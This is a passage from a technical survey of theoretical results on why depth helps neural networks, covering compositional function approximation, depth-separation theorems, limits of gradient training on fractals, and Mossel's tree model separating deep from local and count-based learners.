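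If images came from the deep rendering model, with weak noise and the other conditions met, a convolutional network with the right weights would carry out essentially the right inference. This result concerns what a network can represent. Patel and colleagues did not prove that expectation–maximisation or gradient descent finds those weights, and they left the number of examples needed for learning to future work. This missing account of learning is half of the gap that Mossel pointed out.

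The argument that depth is necessary is based on a parameter count. With 10 classes, 10 levels, four nuisance settings per level and 1,000 values in the picture at each level, a list of all complete templates has about 10.5 billion entries, while the deep model needs about 40 million. However, this compares the deep model only with a method that stores every template. It is not a depth separation, and the generative model alone does not make one likely.

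In the four-pixel example, class A averages 2/3 in the first pixel and 1/3 in the last over the three positions, and class B the reverse. Subtracting the last pixel from the first therefore beats guessing, without any layers. As with the census on a tree above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, a simple sum can pick up some of the signal unless the process is set up to hide it. The rendering papers do not require the process to hide it. Later work on trees addresses the related question of how deep a network must be to carry out belief propagation.

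Patel and colleagues offered experimental evidence for depth. They trained five-layer networks on computer-generated images of planes and everyday objects, with known position, tilt and distance, and measured how well a linear classifier could read each variable from each layer. Information about the object's identity increased from layer to layer, while information about position and tilt rose and then fell. When there were more nuisance variables, the networks needed more layers to separate them. Patel and colleagues called this strong evidence that depth is necessary. But the experiment only shows how processing is distributed across the layers of a deep network, and they did not report training shallower networks of similar size on the same images for comparison.

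## Compositional functions, from 2016

Patel and colleagues counted templates to argue for depth, but they did not prove that a shallower network would fail. Such proofs came from research on compositional functions, the last of the accounts that Mossel found incomplete. This research concerns the function a network has to compute, such as the map from a photograph to its label, and most of it assumes nothing about how the photographs arise.

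A compositional function is a function of many inputs built by nesting functions of a few inputs each. With eight inputs taken in pairs, it looks like this:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = g₇(g₅(g₁(x₁, x₂), g₂(x₃, x₄)), g₆(g₃(x₅, x₆), g₄(x₇, x₈)))

The nesting forms a tree with b = 2 branches at each node, h = 3 levels and seven nodes above the inputs. Belief propagation has the same nested form. On the nine-leaf tree, each middle node's odds depend on three leaves, and the root's odds depend on those of the three middle nodes.

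### The theorem on network size

Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, asked how many units a network needs to come within ε of a function at every point of the input range. They measured the function's smoothness by r, its number of continuous derivatives, and bounded the size of those derivatives.

A two-layer network can approximate any function of n inputs with smoothness r to accuracy ε using about ε^(−n/r) units. If the function is a binary tree of two-input functions, each with smoothness r, a deep network with the same tree structure needs only about (n − 1)ε^(−2/r) units, in the version given in *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016). For n = 8, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two-layer network needs about 100 million units and the deep one about 700, up to constants. Counting weights and offsets, the two-layer network has a billion parameters and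 the deep one 2,800.

The gap arises because a generic function has far more freedom than a compositional one. Cutting each of the eight axes into ten segments divides the input range into 10⁸ boxes. When r = 1, a generic function can rise in some boxes and dip in others independently, so describing it takes about 10⁸ numbers. The compositional function is built from seven functions of two inputs, each with 10 × 10 boxes, so describing it takes about 700.

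The deep network's advantage shrinks for smoother functions, which have less freedom to vary. The table gives the approximate number of units for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Smoothness r | Two-layer, n = 8 | Deep, n = 8 | Two-layer, n = 32 | Deep, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 700 | 10³² | 3,100 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 70 | 10¹⁶ | 310 |
| 4 | 100 | 22 | 10⁸ | 98 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 10⁴ | 55 |

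The first of the proof's two steps is a result that Mhaskar published in 1996. A polynomial whose degree in each of d variables is below k has k^d coefficients, and about k^d smooth units can reproduce it. A function with smoothness r lies within about k^(−r) of such a polynomial. Setting k^(−r) equal to the target error ε gives about ε^(−d/r) units, which is ε^(−8/r) for a function of eight inputs and ε^(−2/r) for a function of two.

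The second step is to bound the error that builds up through the tree. Suppose each node's small network is within ε of its target g. A node's output then has an error of at most ε from its own network, plus the error passed up from its two children. Because the derivatives are limited, the passed-up error is no larger than the worse of the children's errors. The total therefore grows by at most ε per level and is at most 3ε at the top of the eight-input tree. An error of 1/30 at each node keeps the total within 0.1, and this takes 900 units per node, or 6,300 in all.

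With b inputs per node, the count becomes (n − 1)/(b − 1) nodes of ε^(−b/r) units each. The network may have spare connections as long as it contains the function's tree. Nodes on the same level may also compute different functions, unlike in a convolutional network. Poggio and colleagues tested this last point on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained one five-layer convolutional network in the usual way and another with separate filters at every position. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks of two and five layers. Poggio and colleagues concluded that the advantage comes from connecting each unit to only a small neighbourhood. The poor result of the five-layer fully connected network suggests that depth alone is not enough.

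The theorem proves that about 700 units are enough in a deep network, but it does not prove that a two-layer network needs many more for the same function. The figure of 100 million units for the shallow network is a worst case over all smooth functions. No method whose parameters vary continuously with the target can do better on that whole class, but as Mhaskar and colleagues acknowledge, this implies only that some function in the class is that hard to approximate, and that function may be pathological. It need not be compositional either.

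Poggio and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a specific class of nested functions. They proved that the error of a two-layer network with N units is at least of the order 2^(−N/(n−1)), while the deep network's error is at most of the order N^(−4/n). For n = 8 and N = 70, the bounds are 0.001 and 0.12, ignoring constants. Because the lower bound on the shallow error is smaller than the upper bound on the deep error, the result doesn't establish an advantage for the deep network.

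### Chains of simple steps

Mhaskar and colleagues assumed that the target is compositional. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick gave a reason to expect this in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017). Many physical datasets come from a chain of simple steps, each depending only on the one before. In their main example, about ten cosmological parameters determine how strongly the density of the early universe varied at each scale. These variations determine the pattern of microwave radiation that reaches us, our galaxy adds radio noise, and a satellite records the result. The data grow from about 10 numbers at the first stage to 10¹² at the last.

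Lin and colleagues proved that the best inference can retrace such a chain one stage at a time. Each stage has a shortest summary of the final data that keeps all the information about that stage. Because a stage affects the data only through the next one, its summary can be calculated from the next stage's summary alone. The probability of each starting value is therefore a nested function of the data. In the nine-leaf tree, the odds at the three middle nodes (9, 9 and 1/729) are such a summary, and once they are known, the leaves give no further information about the root.

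This is the clearest link between a hierarchical generative model and a compositional function, but it does not guarantee the conditions that the size theorem requires. Each function in the chain may take the whole of the next summary as input, and it may be hard to compute. On a tree, the separate branches supply the missing condition, because each node's odds depend only on its b children.

Lin and colleagues also asked what it costs to flatten a deep network, that is, to replace it with one that has fewer layers. Their main example is multiplication. Four smooth units can multiply two small numbers u and v, because in the combination

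σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)

the constant and linear parts cancel and the squares leave a multiple of uv. A binary tree of such gates multiplies n numbers with about 4n units. With one layer of units, the smallest network that can be made as accurate as desired by rescaling its weights has 2ⁿ. For 32 numbers, that is about 128 units against 4.3 billion.

The number of units a shallow network needs to compute the product depends heavily on the inputs and the accuracy required. If every input is 0 or 1, a single unit computes the product exactly, as max(0, x₁ + … + x_n − n + 1). If every input is −1 or 1, the product depends only on the sum of the inputs, and a two-layer network needs about n units. For 32 numbers drawn at random between −1 and 1, the product is usually so close to zero that a network that always outputs zero has an average squared error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The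 theorem supplies the lower bound for shallow networks that Mhaskar and colleagues lacked, but only for a demanding standard of accuracy.

### Telgarsky's sawtooth

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a separation that holds even for the average error. He started with a triangle function on the interval from 0 to 1, which rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Two units compute it, as 2 max(0, z) − 4 max(0, z − ½). Applying the function to its own output gives two triangles, because that output covers the whole interval once as it rises and once as it falls. Each further application doubles the number of triangles. After 20 applications, which take 40 units, the function has 524,288 triangles and crosses the height ½ about a million times.

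The graph of a two-layer network of m such units is a line with at most m bends, so it crosses the height ½ at most m + 1 times. With fewer than 262,000 units, it crosses ½ less than a quarter as often as the sawtooth does. By Telgarsky's counting argument, it is therefore on the wrong side of ½ throughout at least a quarter of the intervals between the sawtooth's crossings.

His earlier *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) gives the general reason. Adding two functions with 10 pieces each yields at most 20 pieces, while feeding one into the other can yield 100. The limit on the number of crossings therefore has the number of layers in the exponent and the number of units only in the base. Telgarsky's main theorem shows that for every k, there is a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but on which any network with at most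 k layers and 2^k units has an average error of at least 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a network with at most 20 layers needs more than a million to bring its average error below 1/64.

The sawtooth is a poor model of a label, since it depends on a single input and reverses direction hundreds of thousands of times. Deep networks also have an advantage on it only when size is measured by the number of units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) instead measures a network by a norm that reflects the size of its weights. For the sawtooth after L applications, this norm is at least (2^L − 1)2^L at any depth, which grows exponentially with L and is about 10¹² for L = 20.

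### A separation at every depth

Telgarsky compared networks of very different depths. In the same year, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir published an exponential separation between three layers and two. For the next decade, nobody proved such a separation between two fixed depths of three or more. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved one for every pair of neighbouring depths.

For each k of 2 or more, he constructed a function of n inputs that a network of k + 1 layers can compute with a width of at most a constant times n⁴. Under a matching distribution of inputs, any network of k layers with width up to 2ⁿ/(2n(k − 1)) has an average squared error of at least 1/24, however large its weights. For n = 40 and k = 2, a three-layer network can compute the function with a width of at most 2.6 million times the constant, while any two-layer network with a width of up to 13.7 billion has at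 least that error.

The construction starts with a tent-shaped function of one input, which no linear function fits well. Safran places 2ⁿ tiny copies of it near the corners of an n-dimensional cube, shifting the corners slightly so that no flat surface cuts through more than n copies. Each unit in a network's first layer bends along one flat surface, so a first layer of width w bends inside at most wn copies. On every other copy the layer is linear, so the remaining layers have to fit the tent on their own. The deeper network uses its extra layer to fold all the copies onto one another. Repeating the construction with copies of copies adds one layer each time.

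In Safran's version, the data lie at a distance from the origin that grows exponentially with n³, and shrinking them makes the function exponentially steep. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir had shown why such extremes are hard to avoid. For well-behaved functions and data, proving an exponential separation from networks of four or more layers would settle long-standing open problems about circuits built from threshold gates. Safran also separated four layers from three for a function of moderate slope on an ordinary cube, but that result applies only when the three-layer network must match the function exactly at every point.

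Safran describes a trade-off by Krishnan and Mossel that also concerns exact computation. A network of constant width with n + 1 layers can exactly compute a product function on n binary inputs, but at any smaller depth D the width w must satisfy w^D ≥ c · 2ⁿ for some constant c.

### Training can miss the small network

These results all concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested this on fractals, which have a hierarchy by construction. Their simplest example is the Cantor set. Its construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After h rounds, 2^h intervals of length 3^(−h) remain. Positive examples come from these intervals, excluding a small margin at each end, and negative examples come from the gaps.

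A network of width 10 with 2h + 1 layers can classify these points perfectly. Each block of layers folds the two halves of the set onto each other, so the next block can process them as one. A network with only D layers needs a width of at least about 2^(h/D)/e, where e ≈ 2.718.

How hard the set is to learn depends on where the negative examples lie. Let p_j be the share of them that comes from the gaps removed in round j. A classifier that knows only the first j rounds is right with probability

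P(j) = ½ + ½(p₁ + … + p_j).

If the negatives are spread evenly over five rounds, this accuracy climbs through 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent, but if they all come from the last round, it stays at 50 per cent until the final step.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in the second case, gradient descent has nothing to follow. Take a network with D layers of width w. Draw each unit's weights evenly from −1/(2c) to 1/(2c), where c is its number of inputs, and set all offsets to ½. Measure the loss as max(0, 1 − y · output), with y = 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Choose a failure probability δ and a round j < h with

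j > log(4Dw²/δ)/log(3/2).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no slope of the loss with respect to a weight exceeds 5(P(j) − ½), and none with respect to an offset exceeds 3(P(j) − ½). If all the negatives come from the last round, P(j) is ½, every slope is zero and the error is 50 per cent. For example, a network with 77 layers of width 10 can represent the set with 38 rounds, but with probability at least 99 per cent it starts at a point where the gradient is zero.

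The intervals left after j rounds cover only (2/3)^j of the line, so the bends of a randomly initialised network almost certainly miss them, and the network is a straight line on each interval. Within an interval from the next-to-last round, the negative examples fill the middle third and the positive examples fill the two outer thirds, with equal total probability and the same centre. Any straight line has the same average over both groups, so no small change in the network's weights separates them.

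The 38-round example uses intervals of length 7 × 10⁻¹⁹, much finer than the detail in any real dataset. The theorem covers only the exact gradient at the starting point. For training on random batches, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the loss is flat almost everywhere and that random steps are therefore unlikely to reach a good solution.

Their experiments suggest that the problem arises at much coarser scales too. They trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set built in five rounds. When they spread the negatives evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better and used their parameters more efficiently, and a wide enough five-layer network had almost no error. As they shifted the negatives toward the last rounds, accuracy fell sharply. On another fractal, a triangle made of three copies of itself, the shift had no effect once the network was wide enough.

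Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that this is general: if shallow networks are exponentially close to guessing on a target, gradient-based training of deep networks fails on it too. With Yehudai and Shamir, they proved a version in 2021, under the following conditions:

- The inputs are spread evenly over a cube whose dimension d stays fixed while the target becomes more complicated.
- No three-layer network of width 2d · α^d reduces the loss by more than 1/α below that of guessing, where α grows faster than any power of the target's complexity.
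- The deep model has a moderate number of parameters and a standard random start, and its output varies smoothly with the parameters. The proof does not cover max(0, x) units.
- Training uses the exact gradient over the whole distribution, for a moderate number of steps.

Under these conditions, the deep model's loss stays close to its initial value. Malach and colleagues also proved a result for problems in which the number of inputs grows. It covers algorithms that use only averages over the data, each known with a small error, and most standard learning methods can work this way. Such an algorithm can learn a class of targets slightly better than guessing if and only if some fixed-feature method of moderate size can fit them slightly better than guessing.

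Neither result covers training on one example at a time. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that neural networks trained this way can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so a proof that such training fails would have to rely on unproven assumptions about computational hardness.

The objection concerns only whether a shallow method can do slightly better than guessing. A trained deep network could still get a target almost entirely right where a shallow method gets it only slightly right. Since 2018, several researchers have proved that gradient descent does learn particular hierarchies. Above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the census easily does better than guessing. Two-layer networks seem to do so on Eldan and Shamir's function as well, since they appear to fit it roughly. Malach and colleagues leave open whether training a three-layer network can learn that function accurately.

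Safran's functions do not meet this condition. A constant guess of ½ has an average squared error of 1/12, and he proves that a network with k layers of width w cannot have an error below (1/12)(1 − wn/2ⁿ)^(k−1). For any moderate width, that is almost exactly 1/12. The 2021 theorem does not apply directly, because it keeps the number of inputs fixed, but the conjecture suggests that gradient descent would fail on these functions at any depth. The strongest proofs that depth is necessary therefore concern the functions that deep networks are least likely to learn.

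### Compositional sparsity

Poggio and his co-authors have since argued that compositional structure is almost universal. They call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from functions of a few inputs each, connected in any pattern without loops. They had already extended the size theorem from trees to such patterns, where each node needs about ε^(−b/r) units for its own b and r. In 2025, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, including Poggio, argued that every efficiently computable function has this form, because a program that runs in time polynomial in n can be unrolled into a circuit of two-input gates whose number is also polynomial in n.

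This answers the complaint that compositional functions are a mathematician's special case, but not the objection about training. For example, the parity of a hidden subset of the inputs is compositionally sparse, because a tree of two-input gates computes it. Yet no moderately sized set of fixed features fits all parities even slightly better than guessing, so by the second result of 2021, no efficient algorithm that relies on averages can learn them. If every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, sparsity can't distinguish the functions that training finds from those it misses.

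*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines what training does when a compositional solution is known to exist. It uses images from Picbreeder, where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among mutated networks. Each network computes a pixel's colour from its position, and together the pixels form a picture such as a skull, a butterfly or an apple. The evolved networks are sparse, and their parts correspond to recognisable features of the picture. Networks trained by gradient descent can match the same picture closely while spreading each feature over many units.

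To measure the difference, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the object. A network's score is the share of its non-zero weights that pass this test. After training, they repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. The pruned networks scored above zero for all three pictures. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, so the pattern of connections mattered more than their number.

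Do and colleagues also varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and dropped quickly on both sides. The size theorem does not predict this peak, since a network larger than the function's tree can represent the function just as well. The surplus layers evidently still affected the result of training.

The evidence is limited to small, fully connected networks that each reproduce a single picture, and another model scores the results. The networks are trained on every pixel of their target, so the score measures how a solution is organised, not how many examples are needed to learn one.

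## Mossel's tree model, 2016 to 2018

Mossel pointed out that none of the three earlier accounts supplies both halves of the argument for depth. He tried to supply both with one model simple enough to prove that an efficient algorithm can learn it and that algorithms of a restricted kind cannot. He posted the first version of his paper in 2016 and the last in 2018.

Mossel took the model from evolution. Deep learning is very good at identifying animals and breeds from photographs, and those animals descend from common ancestors by a branching process that Darwin described as a tree. Biologists now reconstruct such trees from DNA, in a field called phylogenetics. DNA has two advantages over photographs as a test case. Researchers know the basic process that generates it, and they know which algorithms recover the tree and how much data those algorithms need. Mossel believes that hierarchical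 generative models also describe images and language very well, but he calls those models "yet to be discovered".

### A tree whose leaves are data points

In the broadcast process described so far, the leaves of the tree are the features of one data point, such as the pixels of one photograph. In Mossel's model, each leaf is a whole data point, and the tree contains every data point there is.

Each node carries a string of k letters from an alphabet of q symbols. The root's string is random, and each node passes its string on to its b children with random changes. After h levels there are n = b^h strings at the leaves. Here n is the number of data points and k is the length of each input, which may be as short as a multiple of log n or as long as a power of n.

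A node can have several labels, and it inherits all the labels of its parent. Each label first appears at a single node, so it covers that node's whole subtree. For example, German shepherds are a subtree of dogs, and dogs are a subtree of mammals. The learner receives the strings of all the leaves but the labels of only a few, and has to label the rest, which makes this a semi-supervised learning problem.

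Each data point also has its own hierarchy, which is the path from the root to its leaf. A node high on the path might determine the species and the background of a picture, while the leaf determines its pixels. If all edges on the same level follow the same rules, every path passes the root's string through the same h layers, with fresh noise at each layer. This resembles a network running from its most abstract layer down to the pixels. Two data points are close relatives if their paths separate only near the end.

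### Three rules for passing on a string

Mossel defined three variants of the model, each closer to deep learning than the one before.

When the letters are independent, each letter of the parent's string goes through the broadcast process separately. With two or four symbols, this is a standard model of DNA evolution.

With re-encoded letters, every edge also has a permutation of the alphabet. A child that copies its parent's letter applies this permutation, so an A might become G on one edge and T on another. This imitates a neural network, where a large number in one layer need not mean the same thing as a large number in the next. The permutations may be random, the same for all edges on a level, or chosen by an adversary to make the learner fail.

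In the version with interacting letters, the parent's letters first mutate independently. A known rewiring, which depends only on the level, then reorders them, and each neighbouring pair passes through a one-to-one function that returns two new letters. If the symbols are the ten digits, for example, (3, 7) might become (8, 2) and (3, 6) might become (1, 5), so changing one of the parent's letters can change two of the child's. The rewiring has to separate letters that were neighbours. A letter therefore depends on two letters one level up, up to four letters two levels up, and so on, much as a unit in a convolutional network depends on a patch that widens with depth.

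The later layers of an image classifier usually hold fewer numbers than the image and discard detail, but none of the three variants includes this. In all three, every string has k letters, the functions are one-to-one, and only the mutations destroy information. Mossel calls the step from one encoding to the next important but deliberately leaves its difficulties aside.

### Recovering the tree

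Mossel's positive theorem covers all three variants under two conditions. The first is that the strings have at least C log n letters, for some constant C. The second is that either bλ² is above 1, or bλ is above 1 by some fixed margin and the number of symbols q is large enough for that margin. With a probability that approaches 1 as the tree grows, an efficient algorithm then computes the tree distance between any two leaves. It also correctly labels every leaf whose label is well represented, meaning that the labelled data include leaves below at least two different children of the label's top node.

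The algorithm begins by comparing strings. With independent letters, two leaves D edges apart have the same letter in a given position with probability λ^D + (1 − λ^D)/q. For b = 4, λ = 0.4, q = 1,000 and strings of 1,000 letters, the table gives the average number of matching positions.

| Relationship | Edges apart | Matching letters out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 2 | 161 |
| First cousins | 4 | 27 |
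| Second cousins | 6 | 5 |
| Distant relatives | many | 1 |

Two strings with more than 80 matches are almost certainly siblings. The probability that a given pair of siblings has fewer than 80 matches is below 10⁻¹², so in a tree with 12 levels and 17 million leaves, the algorithm will very probably find all 25 million sibling pairs. The probability of an error shrinks exponentially with the length of the strings, so squaring the number of leaves only requires strings about twice as long. This is why a length proportional to log n is enough.

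This comparison works only for close relatives. If two leaves' last common ancestor is 12 levels up, the fraction of their letters that match exceeds chance by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too little to detect in strings of any reasonable length. To find relationships higher in the tree, the algorithm has to reconstruct the ancestors' strings.

Mossel's 2004 survey explains how this is possible even below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. If there are very many letters and two children of a node have the same one, it is almost certainly the parent's. In the example, at least two of four children copy their parent's letter 52 per cent of the time. Two children that drew random letters agree by chance about 0.2 per cent of the time.

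Applying this rule at every level would not work, however. If the algorithm identifies a letter only when two children with identified letters agree on it, the share of letters it identifies drops from 52 per cent after one level to 20 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three. Looking several levels down at once solves this problem. The average number of descendants that inherit a node's letter by unbroken copying grows by a factor of bλ = 1.6 per level, so a few levels down there are usually several copies or none. In the limit of very many symbols, a letter reaches the leaves of a tall tree through at least one child 77 per cent of the time and through at least two children 36 per cent.

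The reconstructed strings contain errors, but the error rate doesn't build up. Each round starts with strings whose correlation with the true strings is above a fixed minimum and produces ancestors' strings that are also above this minimum. The algorithm then compares the reconstructed strings to find the next set of close relatives, reconstructs their ancestors, and continues this way to the root.

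Only the last step uses labels. Once the algorithm has the tree, it finds the last common ancestor of the leaves known to have a given label and assigns that label to everything below it. Two labelled leaves per label are enough if they descend from different children of the label's top node.

The method came from phylogenetics. In *Phase transitions in Phylogeny*, Mossel had proved a version for trees with two symbols in which every internal node has at least two children. For balanced trees above the threshold 2λ² = 1, a multiple of log n letters is enough to recover the tree, while below it some trees require a number of letters that grows as a power of n. *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference* (2015) explains that good estimates of the ancestors' strings make the rest of the tree shallower, so its deeper parts become much easier to recover.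 It also notes that, in general, every method needs at least on the order of log n letters.

### Undoing the codes

When letters are re-encoded, two siblings may use different codes, so in its first step the algorithm tries every permutation of the alphabet and keeps the one that produces the most matches between the two strings. For close relatives, the best permutation is unique and equals the true translation between their codes. The algorithm then translates all the siblings into one sibling's code and reconstructs the parent in that code. Trying all q! permutations takes a lot of computation, but the amount per pair of strings doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

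Interacting letters are harder, because each edge can now randomly change pairs of letters. Mossel's argument is easiest to follow on a q-by-q board where each square stands for a pair of letters. A mutation of one letter moves a pair along its row or column, and only mutations of both letters can move it elsewhere. With ten symbols and λ = 0.8, if we know one sibling's pair, the other sibling has the same pair 46 per cent of the time. Each of the 18 pairs that differ from it in one letter appears 2.4 per cent of the time, and each of the 81 pairs that differ in both letters appears 0.13 per cent of the time.

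From these frequencies, the algorithm can identify which pairs belong to the same row or column, although the edge has scrambled their names. Pairs in one row are all neighbours of each other, but a pair from the row and a pair from the column are not, so the algorithm can also separate the two lines that cross at a square. Repeating this for every square recovers the whole board, except for which lines are rows and which are columns. The rewiring resolves this because it has separated the pairs, so only the correct choice makes the reconstructed string match that of a sister node. The original names of the letters remain unknown, as they do with re-encoded letters, but the algorithm doesn't need them.

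### Local and count-based algorithms

For the negative half of the argument, Mossel defined two restricted classes of algorithm and counted every algorithm in neither class as deep.

A local algorithm has access to all the labelled data, but it labels each unlabelled string without using the other unlabelled strings. One example is a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each string the label of the most similar labelled string.

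A count-based algorithm, which Mossel calls "shallow", receives all the unlabelled strings, but for the labelled ones it receives only a count for each combination of label, position and symbol. For instance, it may learn that 4,210 of the strings labelled "dog" have a C in position 17, but not which strings these are or what else they contain. In a less restricted version, the counts cover combinations of up to s positions. If s equals k, the counts contain all the labelled data and the restriction disappears.

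Mossel compared both classes on the same problem. Each of the M = b^(h₀) nodes on some level h₀ gets a distinct label at random. Below each of these nodes, two nodes on a lower level h₁ are chosen at random so that their last common ancestor is the labelled node. The learner knows the labels of all the leaves below the chosen nodes and of no other leaves. Since every label is well represented, the recovery algorithm labels all the leaves correctly under the conditions of the positive theorem, while a random guess is right with probability 1/M.

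For local algorithms, the probability of labelling a random unlabelled leaf correctly is at most

(1/M)(1 + O(k q λ^(h − h₁))),

where O(…) means at most a constant times the expression in the brackets. The bound holds for every λ below 1, on both sides of the Kesten–Stigum threshold. To prove it, Mossel gives the algorithm extra help. For each label, it learns the exact string of one ancestor in the upper part of the tree, chosen so that the correct label's ancestor is the point where the unlabelled leaf's own path joins the labelled part. But at least h − h₁ levels of mutation separate this ancestor from the leaf, so a single letter of the leaf is at most about 1 + qλ^(h − h₁) times as likely under the correct label as under another. Over k letters these factors multiply to little more than 1, and the leaf on its own says almost nothing about its label.

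For count-based algorithms, the probability is at most

1/M + C · M · e^(−c(h − h₁)),

provided that bλ² is below 1. The constants C and c depend on λ, on the length of the strings and on the size of the combinations in the tallies, but not on the height h − h₁ of the labelled blocks. Both bounds apply however much computing time the algorithm has.

### Why the tallies lose the ancestor

The second bound depends on comparing the tallies of two blocks whose top nodes have different symbols. The census theorem in *Information flow on trees* shows that, below the threshold, these tallies become indistinguishable as the blocks get taller, but not how fast. Mossel needed the difference to shrink exponentially.

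He got the rate from Janson and Mossel (2004), *Robust reconstruction on trees is determined by the second eigenvalue*, which studied broadcast processes whose leaves are noisy or partly hidden. Suppose an observer sees each leaf with probability δ. If bλ² is below 1 and δ is small enough, the information the visible leaves give about the root shrinks exponentially with the height of the tree.

To apply Janson and Mossel's result to tallies, Mossel cuts the block into an upper and a lower part. The lower part consists of many small trees of equal height. He makes this height large enough that each small tree's tallies can be treated as drawn, with probability 1 − δ, from a distribution that does not depend on the tree's top symbol, and only with probability δ from one that does. Someone who sees the top symbols of only the small random share of trees in the second case could then produce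 tallies for the whole block with exactly the right probabilities. But by Janson and Mossel's result, that person knows almost nothing about the top of the block, so the tallies give almost no information about it either.

Mossel concludes that the tallies of all the labelled data can be split in the same way. With probability 1 − η, where η is small, they come from a distribution that is the same for every assignment of labels to nodes, so the algorithm can only guess. Its chance of success is therefore at most 1/M + η.

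The recovery algorithm can succeed on the same tree because it sees each leaf string in full. A full string is strong evidence about the leaf's parent, and two siblings that agree are nearly conclusive. Tallies mix leaves from different families, so they provide only weak evidence, and below the threshold this evidence fades from level to level.

### Four children and a copying probability of 0.4

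With b = 4, both halves of the argument apply if λ is between 0.25 and 0.5, because bλ is then above 1 and bλ² is below 1. For example, at λ = 0.4, bλ is 1.6 and bλ² is 0.64.

The positive theorem also requires enough symbols but doesn't say how many. *Information flow on trees* provides a lower limit. No method can infer anything about the root of a tall tree if

bλ²/(λ + 2(1 − λ)/q) ≤ 1.

For the example this is 0.64/(0.4 + 1.2/q) ≤ 1, which holds for q up to 5, so recovery needs at least six symbols. With two symbols, every method fails wherever counting does, so there is no separation. The value used before, q = 1,000, is far above this minimum of six.

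Suppose that each of the root's four children has its own label, so that M = 4, and that the labelled blocks start on level 4. One leaf in 32 is then labelled. If the strings are long enough, the recovery algorithm labels every leaf correctly. A count-based algorithm can use the same method to sort the unlabelled leaves into four groups, because it has access to their full strings. To name the groups, it has to match the strings it has reconstructed near the top of the tree with the tallies. If the tallies carry no information, each name has a one in four chance of being right.

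If the top node of a block has a certain symbol in some position, the tally of that symbol is higher than usual. The table shows how fast the tallies lose this information by comparing the excess with the tally's random spread, first for one position and then for 30,000 positions together. The last column assumes that the algorithm knows the strings at the tops of the blocks exactly, although it could not reconstruct them that well.

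| Levels in the tree | Leaves | Excess ÷ spread, one position | Excess ÷ spread, 30,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 2.5 | 430 |
| 34 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.018 | 3 |
| 64 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.00002 | 0.004 |

On the tree with 64 levels, the count-based algorithm labels only about 1 in 4 strings correctly, even with tallies of more than 10³⁶ labelled strings per label. The recovery algorithm needs two labelled strings per label, as long as it can read them in full.

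On the tree with 12 levels, however, the tally of the top node's symbol is on average 43 above its usual value of 131, with a spread of 17, so a count-based algorithm could easily name the groups. With these parameters, the separation therefore appears only on trees far larger than any dataset. A smaller λ would make it appear on smaller trees. At λ = 0.3, the squared ratio of excess to spread would be multiplied by 0.36 per level instead of 0.64, and the tallies would become uninformative in less than half as many levels.

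The separation also depends on the strings being short. Positions evolve independently, so their evidence adds up. At λ = 0.4, the tallies remain useful on trees of any height if string length grows faster than about n^0.32. The recovery algorithm needs a string length of only a multiple of log n, so it has the advantage at lengths between the two.

### Layers, labels and tallies

Mossel's "shallow" refers to the form in which an algorithm receives the labelled data, not to its number of layers, so the result does not prove that deep networks beat networks with few layers on hierarchical data. Some familiar methods are shallow in this sense. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the frequencies of single letters under each label, and fitting a linear classifier by least squares requires only the tallies of pairs. A two-layer network trained on the labelled strings does not count as shallow,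 because gradient descent processes each string as a whole. The theorem does not limit what such a network could learn from the strings, or from tallies that cover all k positions at once.

The limit on local algorithms does apply to a network trained in the ordinary supervised way. Such a network learns from labelled examples and then classifies each new input by itself, so it is local by definition, whatever its depth. On the test problem with very tall blocks, even a network with a thousand layers would do about as well as random guessing. Mossel notes that local algorithms are closely related to supervised learning, but most of the successes the hypothesis is supposed to explain, such as image classifiers trained on labelled photographs, come from supervised networks. The advantage in his model belongs to methods that use the relations among unlabelled data points. Gaitonde and colleagues,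 who include Mossel, accordingly describe the result as a separation in the semi-supervised setting.

Like a deep network, Mossel's recovery algorithm works upwards level by level and builds each level's description from the one below, which is also the idea of layerwise training. But it is a combinatorial procedure that relies on the data coming exactly from the model, and Mossel did not train any network. He asked whether the standard optimisation methods of deep learning could recover such models as efficiently, and expected this to be hard to settle. He observed that even in phylogenetics it took considerable work to prove that the most probable tree is the correct one, and that nobody had proved that the standard algorithms find it.

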